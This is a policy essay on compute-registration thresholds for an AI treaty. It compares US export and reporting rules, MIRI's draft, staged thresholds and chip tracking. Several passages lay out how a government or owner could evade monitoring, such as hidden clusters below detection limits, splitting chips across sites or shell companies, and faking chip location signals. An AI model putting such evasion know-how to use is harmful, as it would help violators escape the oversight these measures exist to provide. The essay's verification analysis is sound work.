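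Counting chips instead of TPP would have made the lowest step looser over time. A thousand H100s have a TPP of 15.8 million and a thousand B200s have 36 million, so a buyer could have more than doubled its computing speed at the next upgrade without reaching the step. The condition against linking was a better idea, because it would have stopped buyers from combining several small orders into one large cluster. But it was a promise about what a buyer would do after delivery, and enforcing it would have required visits to check the cables.

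| US line | H100-equivalents | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 exemption | 1,700 | chips delivered to one recipient in a year | never enforced, rescinded |
| March 2026 draft, lowest step | 1,000 with H100s, about 2,275 with B200s | chips | draft only |
| November 2026 rule | 758 | remote computing for companies from listed countries | in force |

In 2025, BIS was willing to let a single buyer receive 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but in 2026 it regarded 758 as significant. The figures differ partly because the first was an allowance for ordinary buyers, while the second is a limit on customers the US government already distrusts.

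### How much training fits under the line

A Chinese company could rent 758 H100s in a large data centre and stay just within the limit, and it could do a lot with them. These times assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, as before.

| Training compute | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's proposed ban) | 15 days |
| 4 × 10^24 (roughly DeepSeek-R1) | 2 months |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 5 months |
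| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 11 months |
| 10^26 (California's SB 53) | 4.2 years |
| 5 × 10^26 (the largest runs of 2025) | 21 years |

Under the rule, a company could therefore match DeepSeek-R1 in a couple of months on rented chips, but could not match the largest American runs in any useful time. That may suit a government that wants to keep a lead over its rivals, but not a treaty with a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because an unregistered owner could break the ban in about two weeks.

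If a treaty set its registration threshold at 758 H100s, its ban would have to start at about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP for a single unregistered cluster to need two years to reach it. This is between the EU's threshold and California's, and about twice the compute used to train GPT-4.

The burden on owners would be much lighter than under MIRI's draft. At the 2025 price, 758 H100s cost about $23 million. The hospital with one server, the rendering company with 50 gaming cards, Stanford and the Ohio Supercomputer Center would not have to register. Texas A&M's VISION cluster would be just over the line, with 760 H200s and a TPP of about 12.03 million. On the Pareto curve from the section on universities and businesses, a threshold of 758 H100s would cover between 115 and 132 clusters for every 100 above 1,000 H100-equivalents, compared with at least 791 for the 16-chip threshold.

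### Licensing some customers or registering every cluster

The export rule spares small owners mainly by applying only to certain customers, so these comparisons don't make the American figure a good precedent for a treaty threshold in the hundreds of chips. A German university can rent or buy 5,000 H100s without being subject to the 12 million line, provided it isn't working for a company from a listed country. BIS could have set the line at 100 H100s without affecting the university, though many more Chinese customers would have been covered. A register of all clusters would include owners from every country, so unless the treaty adds exemptions, only the threshold can keep a hospital off the register while including a suspicious data centre.

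A licensing rule also gives the government much less information than a register would. BIS learns about a data centre when somebody applies for a licence, files a report or is caught breaking the rule. An operator with no restricted customers has nothing to apply for, however many chips it owns. The monthly reports on exempt shipments to the five countries come closest to a register, but they cover only some buyers. An inspector could not calculate from the rule's paperwork how many H100-equivalents are in Malaysia or how many are missing.

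Ownership is also harder to follow than hardware. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore start-up that rents 900 H100s, the data centre can go over the line overnight with the same chips doing the same work. A register of sites, chips and serial numbers would need no new entry, but it wouldn't show that the chips now serve somebody else. A treaty meant to track such changes would also have to require the names of large remote users.

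The rule's distinction between customers would be very hard to carry over into an agreement with China. The US government can decide alone that Chinese companies need a licence and German ones don't, but Chinese negotiators would be very unlikely to accept a treaty on those terms. The rule also depends on American control of the technology. It can affect a data centre in Brazil because the chips come from a US supply chain, but it gives BIS no information about Chinese-made chips inside China, which a treaty would have to count.

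The presumption against uncooperative data centres would transfer more easily to a treaty. The treaty could require chip sellers to obtain the buyer's registration number, or a signed statement that the buyer's cluster will stay below the threshold, before delivery, and to refuse buyers who provide neither. This would shift some of the work of finding small clusters to companies that already know their customers, but it would do nothing about chips sold before the treaty or traded on the black market.

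## The 10^20 FLOP/s reporting line in the 2023 US executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, three years before the export rule, required US owners to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to the Commerce Department. By the lower of the two usual counts, that takes about 50,000 H100s, which is about 67 times the 758 in the export rule and more than 3,000 times MIRI's 16. The duty to report depended on the cluster's size, not on who its customers were, so the order is a closer model for a treaty register than the export rule.

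The order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to Pistillo and colleagues. BIS had drafted a detailed rule to carry out the order, but the rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

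### Two definitions of a large cluster

The order covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected" by a fast network. "Transitively connected" means that if server A is linked to server B, and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster. The cluster's theoretical maximum speed had to reach 10^20 integer (whole-number) or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

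BIS changed several of these conditions in its proposed rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) that September:

| Condition | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | one data centre | none |
| Network speed | over 100 gigabits per second | over 300 gigabits per second |
| Computing speed | 10^20 operations per second | more than 10^20 operations per second |
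| Speed gained by skipping zeros | no instruction | excluded |
| One multiply-accumulate | no instruction | two operations |

Without the location condition, two data centres joined by a fast enough link could have counted as one cluster, much as linked sites do under the 2026 export rule. The proposed rule's higher minimum network speed would have excluded some clusters that the order covered, such as 60,000 H100s on a 200-gigabit network.

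Few owners of large AI clusters would have escaped that way, because connections of 400 gigabits per second or more are standard in modern data centres, according to Rahman. The condition mainly spared clusters with weaker networks. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* notes that some owners build large groups of GPUs without the networking that the most demanding AI work needs. Neither definition specified whether to measure the speed of one cable or the combined speed of all a server's connections. MIRI's draft avoids that problem by adding up the speeds of the connections between servers.

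### Fifty thousand chips or a hundred thousand

Neither version named a number format. This left the threshold uncertain by a factor of two, because an H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Counting the gain from skipping zeros can double the rated speed again.

| How the owner rates an H100 | Trillion operations per second | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 989 | about 101,100 |
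| 8-bit numbers | 1,978 | about 50,600 |
| 8-bit numbers, with the gain from skipping zeros | 3,956 | about 25,300 |

The proposed rule eliminated the last row but still let companies choose between the other two. A company with 70,000 H100s could have performed 6.9 × 10^19 operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 1.4 × 10^20 on 8-bit numbers. It could have used the 16-bit figure and concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report, while a competitor with identical machines used the 8-bit figure and filed a report every quarter.

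The order's wording gives some support to counting either 8-bit or 16-bit operations. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the highest speed on the specification sheet, which for an H100 is the 8-bit one. But the speed had to be "for training AI", and developers usually trained with 16-bit numbers when Biden signed the order. Some have since moved to 8-bit numbers, so on this second reading the number of chips needed to reach the threshold could have halved without any change in the law.

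Newer chips make the problem worse. By the ratings used earlier for Nvidia's B300, a cluster of B300s would reach 10^20 FLOP/s with about 22,500 chips on 8-bit numbers but only about 7,500 on 4-bit numbers. An owner could fairly object that hardly anyone trains a large model in 4-bit arithmetic, but the proposed rule did not list the accepted formats.

BIS already had a measure that avoids this problem, TPP, which gives an H100 the same rating at both precisions. A limit of 1.6 billion TPP would have meant about 101,100 H100s, and a limit of 800 million about 50,600. Epoch AI deals with the same problem in its cluster data by recording two speeds for each system, its maximum and its speed on 16-bit numbers.

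### What BIS wanted to know

The proposed rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to email BIS on a fixed date every quarter if they were acquiring a cluster over the reporting line or planned to do so within six months. The same duty would have applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

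After an owner filed a notice, BIS would have sent questions, and the owner would have had 30 days to answer them. BIS could have asked the owner to correct an incomplete answer within 14 days or to clarify an answer within seven. An owner with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before the reporting duty ended.

A treaty could usefully copy the six months' warning, because if a register lists only existing chips, inspectors learn about a new data centre after it is running. The questions were less useful for tracking hardware. Biden's order required owners to report each cluster's location and computing power, but the topics that BIS listed were about models: training plans, protection against theft, safety tests and other risks. The list was a minimum, so BIS could have added questions about the hardware.

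BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that all of them were "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated the total burden for all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies reported, that would be about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's working time. The estimate covers only paperwork, since the rule didn't provide for resident inspectors or require anyone to move chips.

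The rule was very unlikely to cover a small firm. At $31,000 per chip, 50,600 H100s cost almost $1.6 billion, more than 30 times the $47 million in annual revenue that BIS used as its upper limit for a small data-processing business. The definition of a company could include academic institutions, so universities were not exempt, but they had no clusters this large. Texas A&M's VISION, with 760 H200s, reaches about 1.5% of the required speed even on 8-bit numbers.

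BIS invited comments until 11 October 2024, particularly on the quarterly schedule, the storage of sensitive answers and the thresholds. It had already gathered some of the information in January 2024 through a compulsory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models.

### The number of clusters over the line

Probably no cluster met the threshold when Biden signed the order. A contributor to *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, an online discussion, put the largest clusters at about 20,000 H100s from mid-2023 to early 2024. A cluster of that size does about 4 × 10^19 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about 40% of the threshold.

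Later counts are possible because Epoch AI dates each expansion of the large data centres it tracks and gives the resulting size in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines this unit as the peak performance of one H100, so the 8-bit threshold is 50,600 H100-equivalents and the 16-bit threshold is about twice that.

| Date | Sites over the 8-bit threshold | Sites over the 16-bit threshold | Largest site (H100-equivalents) |
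|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | probably 0 | probably 0 | about 20,000 |
| 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the order | 6 | 0 or 1 | 100,000 |
| 14 June 2026 | 34 | 25 | 760,000 |

The one site whose status was uncertain in January 2025 was Colossus 1, which xAI opened in Memphis in September 2024. If it had exactly 100,000 H100s, its speed on 16-bit numbers was 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 1% below the threshold. Its speed on 8-bit numbers was almost twice the threshold.

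These are counts of sites, which may differ from clusters as the order defined them. Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them, so a few of the 34 might each have been several smaller clusters. Missing sites are probably the bigger source of error. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026 (plausible range 30% to 78%). If the rest were in sites of similar sizes, the true number in June would have been around 75. It was probably lower, because small sites are easier to overlook.

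The number of owners grew more slowly than the number of sites. In January 2025, Google had three of the six sites, and Microsoft and Musk's company had one each. Epoch AI lists no owner for the sixth. By June 2026 there were nine named owners, after Amazon, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and the Chinese company Alibaba joined the list. Alibaba's site is in China, so eight of the nine might have had to report under the BIS proposal. That is within the agency's estimate of up to 15 companies, even though the number of sites had risen almost sixfold.

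According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. At the end of November 2026, the largest was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which Epoch AI rates at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 29 times the 8-bit threshold.

The order's reporting threshold for training runs, 10^26 operations, would also have covered more models over time. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to exceed it was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a month after the order ended. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

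BIS expected the number of reporting companies to grow, and wrote that updates to the thresholds might limit the increase. In practice this would have meant raising the line, because more companies would cross it as clusters grew. Keeping it level with the largest site in the world would have meant raising it to about 2.9 × 10^21 operations per second by November 2026. MIRI's drafters, by contrast, expect to lower their threshold as algorithms improve.

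### What an owner could do just below the line

A cluster just below the reporting line could still train almost any model that existed while the order was in force. At 50% utilisation, it would deliver nearly 5 × 10^19 operations per second.

| Training compute | Time for a cluster just below 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's proposed ban) | 5.6 hours |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 5 days |
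| 10^26 (the order's limit for reporting a run) | 23 days |
| 5 × 10^26 (the largest runs of 2025) | 116 days |

An owner who rated the cluster on 16-bit numbers but trained with 8-bit numbers could halve these times. With just under 101,100 H100s, they could reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

The duty to report large training runs covered part of this gap. A company that used an unreported cluster for a run of more than 10^26 operations would have had to notify BIS of the run, but if it didn't, BIS would have had no record of the cluster to prompt an inquiry. A run just under 10^26 operations on a cluster just under 10^20 FLOP/s required no report. Such a run would have taken a little over three weeks and used almost five times as much compute as training GPT-4 did.

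The gap was even larger for foreign customers. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on rented chips. Until the department wrote its own definition, a model qualified automatically only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the 10^20 FLOP/s line. A Chinese company could have rented 45,000 H100s and trained a model of any size without meeting that interim test. Under the 2026 export rule, a data centre would need a licence to supply the same company with 759 H100s.

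The line was also high relative to the two-year wait in MIRI's draft. A cluster just below the line would take two years to reach a treaty's training limit only if that limit were about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly six times the largest runs of 2025.

### Reporting to a government and reporting to a rival

The order could tolerate these gaps because it didn't limit training. BIS based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. Officials wanted to know how many companies could build powerful models, and whether the military's suppliers could rely on them. If a company with 45,000 H100s filed no report, the government would only have slightly less information about the industry.

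The Act also allows officials to demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, so BIS could have questioned a company below the threshold if something about it seemed worrying. Companies had little reason to hide their data centres, because the government was asking for information and planned to keep their answers confidential. Pistillo and colleagues recommend treating a training threshold as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny, and a regulator with these powers can work with a coarse filter.

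A treaty partner would have no such powers over a rival's companies, and the rival government might be the one breaking the rules. Reports filed only with the US government would not reassure China either. If the treaty banned training above 10^24 FLOP, an unregistered cluster just below the 10^20 FLOP/s line could break the ban within a day. A state could spread 500,000 H100-equivalents across ten such clusters without registering any of them.

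Intelligence analysts might know about all ten sites. Rahman argues that frontier-scale data centres use too much power and land to be hidden, and Scher and colleagues estimate that much smaller sites could probably be found too. But the owners would be following the treaty, so inspectors could not go inside to check what the chips were doing unless the treaty gave them a separate right to visit on suspicion.

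A line this high could still suit a more modest agreement, in which rivals only warned each other about their largest projects. Nine or ten companies would do most of the reporting, and nearly all of them are large enough to have compliance departments already. The agreement would also need its own way to revise the number. Under the order, the Commerce Secretary could do this after consulting other US officials, without any foreign government's consent. Two rivals would have to agree on each change, and the one with more clusters just above the line would gain more from raising it.

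## A threshold that is lowered in stages

A treaty could start with a threshold so high that only a few dozen sites cross it, then lower it as inspectors learn to find smaller ones. Scher and colleagues mention this option in their notes on the MIRI draft. In their example, owners would have ten days to declare every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and bring it under monitoring. They would have another thirty days for sites above 10,000, and smaller sites would follow.

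The first stage would be easy because, by Epoch AI's count, only about 25 sites were that large in June 2026, and intelligence services probably know where all of them are. The later stages would give those services time to expand their search. Scher and colleagues also note the drawback that governments would have more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

### Two timetables

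An appendix to the draft sets a different, mostly faster timetable. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to 16, within two years.

The two timetables leave very different amounts of room for a last-minute violation. The table shows how much training a cluster just below each threshold could do before its deadline, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

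| Timetable | Size of cluster | Deadline | Training possible before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | just under 100,000 | day 40 | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Appendix | just under 10,000 | day 10 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Appendix | just under 1,000 | day 100 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Appendix | just under 100 | two years | 6.2 × 10^24 |

The appendix allows clusters of every size about the same amount of compute, because a cluster with a tenth of the chips gets roughly ten times as long. A training run on any of them could use six to nine times the compute at which the draft's ban begins, or one and a half to two times the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. The example in the notes allows about 40 times as much as the appendix does, or two-thirds of the compute of the largest runs of 2025. Such a run would break the treaty from its first day, but no inspector would be on site to see it. Scher and colleagues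 offer the example only as an illustration, and a drafter who liked the idea could shorten the second window to a few days.

Forty days is also long enough to empty a large data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 eight-chip servers, so its owner would have to remove about 310 a day, which a government could manage with army trucks. To prevent this, the appendix would send staff to the major data centres on the first day to stop chips leaving, and use aircraft to watch for suspicious activity. Every owner above 16 H100-equivalents would also have to report to their own government at once, so only the inspections would happen in stages.

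This removes most of the drawback for private owners, who would already be in breach if they kept quiet while waiting for their stage. It helps much less against a dishonest government, because the reports go to that government first. Such a government wouldn't need the extra forty days, though. Barnett points out that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect, and they would have the whole negotiation period to do so. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty starts, and to collect intelligence on each other's larger sites.

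The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, has been cited as a precedent for staging. The comparison supports a threshold that stops at the smallest site inspectors can find, but gives less support to a timetable that lowers it to 16 chips whether or not inspectors can find clusters that small.

### What inspectors can find at each size

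Scher and colleagues made the rough judgement that searching for clusters gets difficult somewhere between 10,000 chips and 100, but other researchers have since looked at the evidence for it.

Much of it concerns electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server adds to that. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect secret data centres to be hard to detect. Power use is one of the better clues, and Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling the building would add more. (Aaron Scher is also an author of the MIRI draft, so the two works are not independent.)

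| H100s | Chips alone | With the rest of the server | What the site needs for cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 21 kW | ordinary air conditioning |
| 100 | 70 kW | 130 kW | outdoor units like those on many shops and offices |
| 750 | 525 kW | 1 MW | chillers like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 13 MW | cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 130 MW | the same on a much larger scale |

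The row for 750 chips is close to the American export line, at 758.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, made the fullest outside test of what investigators could see at these sizes. In *How to Catch a GPU*, they conclude that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, mostly because of cooling. A site of that size fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside it would look suspicious, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have any cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the owner can use air-cooled chillers, which are also found at hotels, hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container.

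The 10 MW figure is based on a single program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every known data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the only four below that, which had capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one analysis can't show how small a site a well-funded intelligence service could find. The physical argument about cooling equipment is stronger evidence than the four missed sites, and it suggests that more analysts or better pictures would not help much in finding sites with 1,000 chips.

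Electricity records have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 MW, since even the high estimate is only about twice the number of nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors, but they could not visit every site above 100 kW. A hidden cluster would not be on a list of data centres anyway. It would be one of millions of commercial customers with a load of about 100 kW. Samar Ansari adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

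All of these estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner does hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a state could put 100,000 under water, but only under demanding conditions. Maintenance would be easier in a mine, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still to set up, because lorries and staff arriving there attract no attention. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might also generate its own power out of sight.

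Scher and colleagues are more confident about large sites. They argue that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips needs transmission lines that even commercial satellites can see, and that burying the lines would be visible too. They suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images especially promising because chips give off so much heat. These methods should work well at 100,000 chips, where a site uses as much power as heavy industry, and badly at 750, where it gives off about as much heat as a large hospital might.

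Chips could also be hidden inside a declared data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest checking these sites for hidden rooms and using the records of companies that supply data centres with specialised parts other than chips.

Investigators can track chips through sales records as well as by identifying buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could identify the owners of all but about 4.5 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips. They expect further work to reduce the remainder to around a million, which gives a rough upper bound on the largest secret cluster. But investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that only 15% of the world's chips were in sites that Epoch AI had identified, while Epoch AI's own estimate for November 2026 is 45%. By either estimate,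 more than half of the chips are in places that outside researchers haven't identified, though intelligence services presumably know more.

### Thresholds below the detection limit

If the detection limit is near 10,000 H100-equivalents, nearly every registration threshold proposed for a treaty is below it. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a threshold for cluster speed. MIRI's threshold is 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s (roughly 50 to 100 H100s), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require one above 10^18 FLOP/s (roughly 500 to 1,000 H100s). Both conversions depend on the number format.

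Below the detection limit, enforcement depends on people and records. Scher and colleagues rate satellites and power monitoring as very useful to foreign inspectors only at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above. For clusters of 16 to 100, they rely on compulsory reports, sales records and whistleblowers, with inspections to follow up suspicions. They rate sales records as very useful to foreign inspectors even at 16 chips, but as unreliable at that size for a government searching its own territory. The higher rating for foreign inspectors is hard to understand, since they might see only samples of the records.

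These tools work well on an honest owner. The Ohio Supercomputer Center already publishes its chip count and would fill in the form. They also work fairly well on a private company that is tempted to cheat, because its supplier, its technicians and its own government could each expose it. They work less well on a government that cheats, because it collects the reports itself, controls the police who would investigate, and can punish whistleblowers.

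Such a government could put 7,500 undeclared H100s in one industrial building, where they would draw just under 10 MW. They would exceed the limit in the draft's training ban in about 37 hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in about five months. The chips would cost roughly $230 million. In Rahman's simulation, a violator that kept every site within the 16-chip line needed 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion to reach 10^26 FLOP. Only violators who respect the line face that extra cost, and a government that has already decided to break the training ban has little reason to respect it.

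A low threshold would still make a secret site a clear breach if it were leaked, but an unregistered site with 7,500 chips is a breach whether the threshold is 16 or 1,000. The lower threshold matters only for sites with between 16 and 1,000 chips, and a state that can hide 7,500 chips in one place doesn't need sites that small.

This weakens the case for lowering the threshold in stages as inspectors become more capable. Extra time helps them interview technicians and match serial numbers to owners, but it doesn't make the chillers on a 1,000-chip site look any different from a hotel's. The later stages would therefore bring in mainly owners who were willing to come forward, and they could have done so on the first day.

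### When the safe size keeps shrinking

The other reason to lower the line is that the largest safe cluster shrinks as algorithms improve. At the usual estimate of threefold improvement a year, a safe limit of 16 chips falls to about five after one year and two after two years. This is a problem for the appendix's timetable, because inspectors would register the last cluster of 17 chips two years into the treaty, when the line would need to be at two.

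A threefold yearly rate may be too slow. Barnett cites estimates from three to 60 times a year, a spread that reflects the difficulty of measuring progress as much as progress itself. The table shows how long the safe size would take to fall through each range at the lowest and highest of these rates.

| Fall in the safe size (H100-equivalents) | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
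| 10,000 to 1,000 | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 to 100 | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 100 to 16 | 1.7 years | 5 months |
| 16 to 1 | 2.5 years | 8 months |

A treaty that started with a safe threshold of 10,000 chips, roughly the size at which satellites can help detect clusters, would therefore have at most two years before the threshold fell to 1,000, where satellites are much less useful.

While the largest safe cluster is shrinking, the largest one that could go unnoticed is growing, because investigators look at a site's power and each new generation of chips does more work per watt. Ten megawatts can run about 7,700 H100-equivalents in H100 servers, or about 12,700 in Nvidia's B200 servers, which Nvidia lists at 14.3 kilowatts each.

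The draft would ban research into stronger AI to stop algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues worry less about steady progress, which would produce warning signs, than about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself. Another improvement of that size would lower the safe threshold from 16 chips to about two, perhaps before anyone outside one laboratory knew of it.

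The treaty's technical body would look for progress by studying the training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP that it approves and monitors. If models trained with the same compute kept getting better, it could propose a lower threshold. But approved runs can use only listed methods, so the technical body would be measuring progress only among developers who obey the ban. It would miss a secret improvement unless the inventors used it in an approved run.

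The director-general can lower the cluster threshold for thirty days without approval, which could stop a known danger from getting worse while the United States and China talked. But this power suits a sudden discovery better than a threshold that has to fall every few months for years.

### The argument that delay removes the option

If the safe size is shrinking and chips are spreading, governments that wait may have no workable threshold left. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) makes this argument about restraining AI in general. Governments may not want a treaty now, but they should keep the ability to make one.

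The argument depends on which changes governments can undo. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method. Recovering chips after they have spread to many owners would be difficult. A state's refusal to accept inspectors is reversible, because leaders can change their minds. Waiting for political support therefore has a downside, because technical obstacles build up in the meantime, even if the political one disappears by itself.

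A chip-count threshold would lose its usefulness most abruptly if a dangerous model already existed. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a leading model, but a few GPUs are enough to run it. The largest downloadable models would fit in the memory of 13 H100s. If a model of that size were dangerous to run, a 16-chip threshold would exempt some clusters able to run it, and monitoring would have to extend to the kind of servers that hospitals and university departments own. Barnett thinks containment might then be prohibitively hard, and concludes that governments have to act before anyone trains such a model.

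Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, or say how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett uses this as a reason to act early. It also means that a government can't tell from the argument whether it must act in 2026 or could wait until 2030, and a sceptic could raise the same objection every year. Waiting would also give engineers time to develop checks on chips that would let small owners keep their machines at home. But the measures Barnett asks for now are fairly cheap, and most would be useful even if the danger turned out to be smaller than MIRI believes. Governments would record where large stocks of chips are, act against smuggling and require new chips to report their location.

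Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steering those buyers towards rented computing, which would keep hardware in a few large data centres. This would have some of the effect of a low threshold before any treaty existed. It would also burden the owners a high threshold is supposed to spare. A university that wanted its own cluster of 128 H100s might be unable to buy one.

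### Tracking chips from the factory

Some researchers think cluster size would matter less if inspectors followed every chip from the factory to the building where it is installed, because they would not need to recognise the building from the air. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many sites train a model together. They mention sites of about 5,000 chips jointly carrying out a large run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

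The supply chain makes this plausible. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make nearly all the fast memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking chips from these few factories works equally well at any threshold. If tracking succeeds, no new chips can reach hidden sites, and investigators need to search for secret clusters only once, when the treaty begins. In the worst case, governments could stop chip production.

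They assume without testing that this system is technically sufficient. They also don't discuss how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is where a treaty between rivals is most likely to fail. Scher and colleagues note that China is developing its own supply chain, so the system would need foreign inspectors in chip factories in China as well as Taiwan.

For new chips, tracking could replace the cluster threshold almost entirely. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each new chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. Read literally, this leaves no new AI chips for owners below the threshold. That fits poorly with another article, which has governments monitor private sales of more than one H100-equivalent and so assumes that such sales continue. A less strict version could let small owners buy chips but apply the threshold to each owner's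 total purchases across all sites. An owner could then no longer avoid registration by splitting 1,000 chips among 60 buildings, but might still avoid it by splitting them among shell companies.

Checking where a chip is after the sale is harder. Ansari describes a method in which several dozen servers at known places send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one thousandth of a second proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. The servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Even a genuine reply would show only the region, so the method could not distinguish 100 chips in one room from 100 spread across a city. It would help against smuggling, but it can't enforce a limit on cluster size.

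Stronger mechanisms inside the chip, such as a tamper-proof counter of operations, are further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them, or five and a half to eight years in total. With threefold progress each year, a safe threshold of 10,000 chips would fall to about 24 after five and a half years and to one or two after eight.

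The chips that buyers already own are the main reason to keep a cluster threshold. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips will still matter if new production soon dwarfs them, as some people expect, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in two years, before any losses from splitting the work between sites. That is more than ten times as much as the largest runs of 2025 used. Estimates of the number of chips already smuggled into China start at 100,000.

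That stock would shrink over time, because AI chips are typically in use for only a few years. If research stopped, the cluster threshold would matter most in the treaty's first years and less as old chips failed and tracked ones replaced them. But if research continued, the hidden stock would become more dangerous even as its chips failed. Suppose half of them had failed after four years. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the surviving half could do about 40 times as much as the whole stock could on the first day.

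## How the chemical and nuclear treaties set their reporting quantities

Two arms-control systems already cover materials that are useful to weapon makers as well as to ordinary firms and universities. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the chemical industry. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In both cases, drafters had to decide which holdings were small enough to ignore.

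### Chemicals ranked by risk

The convention lists the chemicals it monitors in three schedules. According to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, the checks are strictest for the chemicals that pose the greatest risk. Schedule 1 contains substances such as sarin and mustard gas, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks that can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that plastics makers now use in bulk. A last group, other organic chemicals, covers carbon compounds on no schedule.

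| Chemicals | Site declares above (per year) | Routine inspections possible above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, in research and medical laboratories | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2, most dangerous | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
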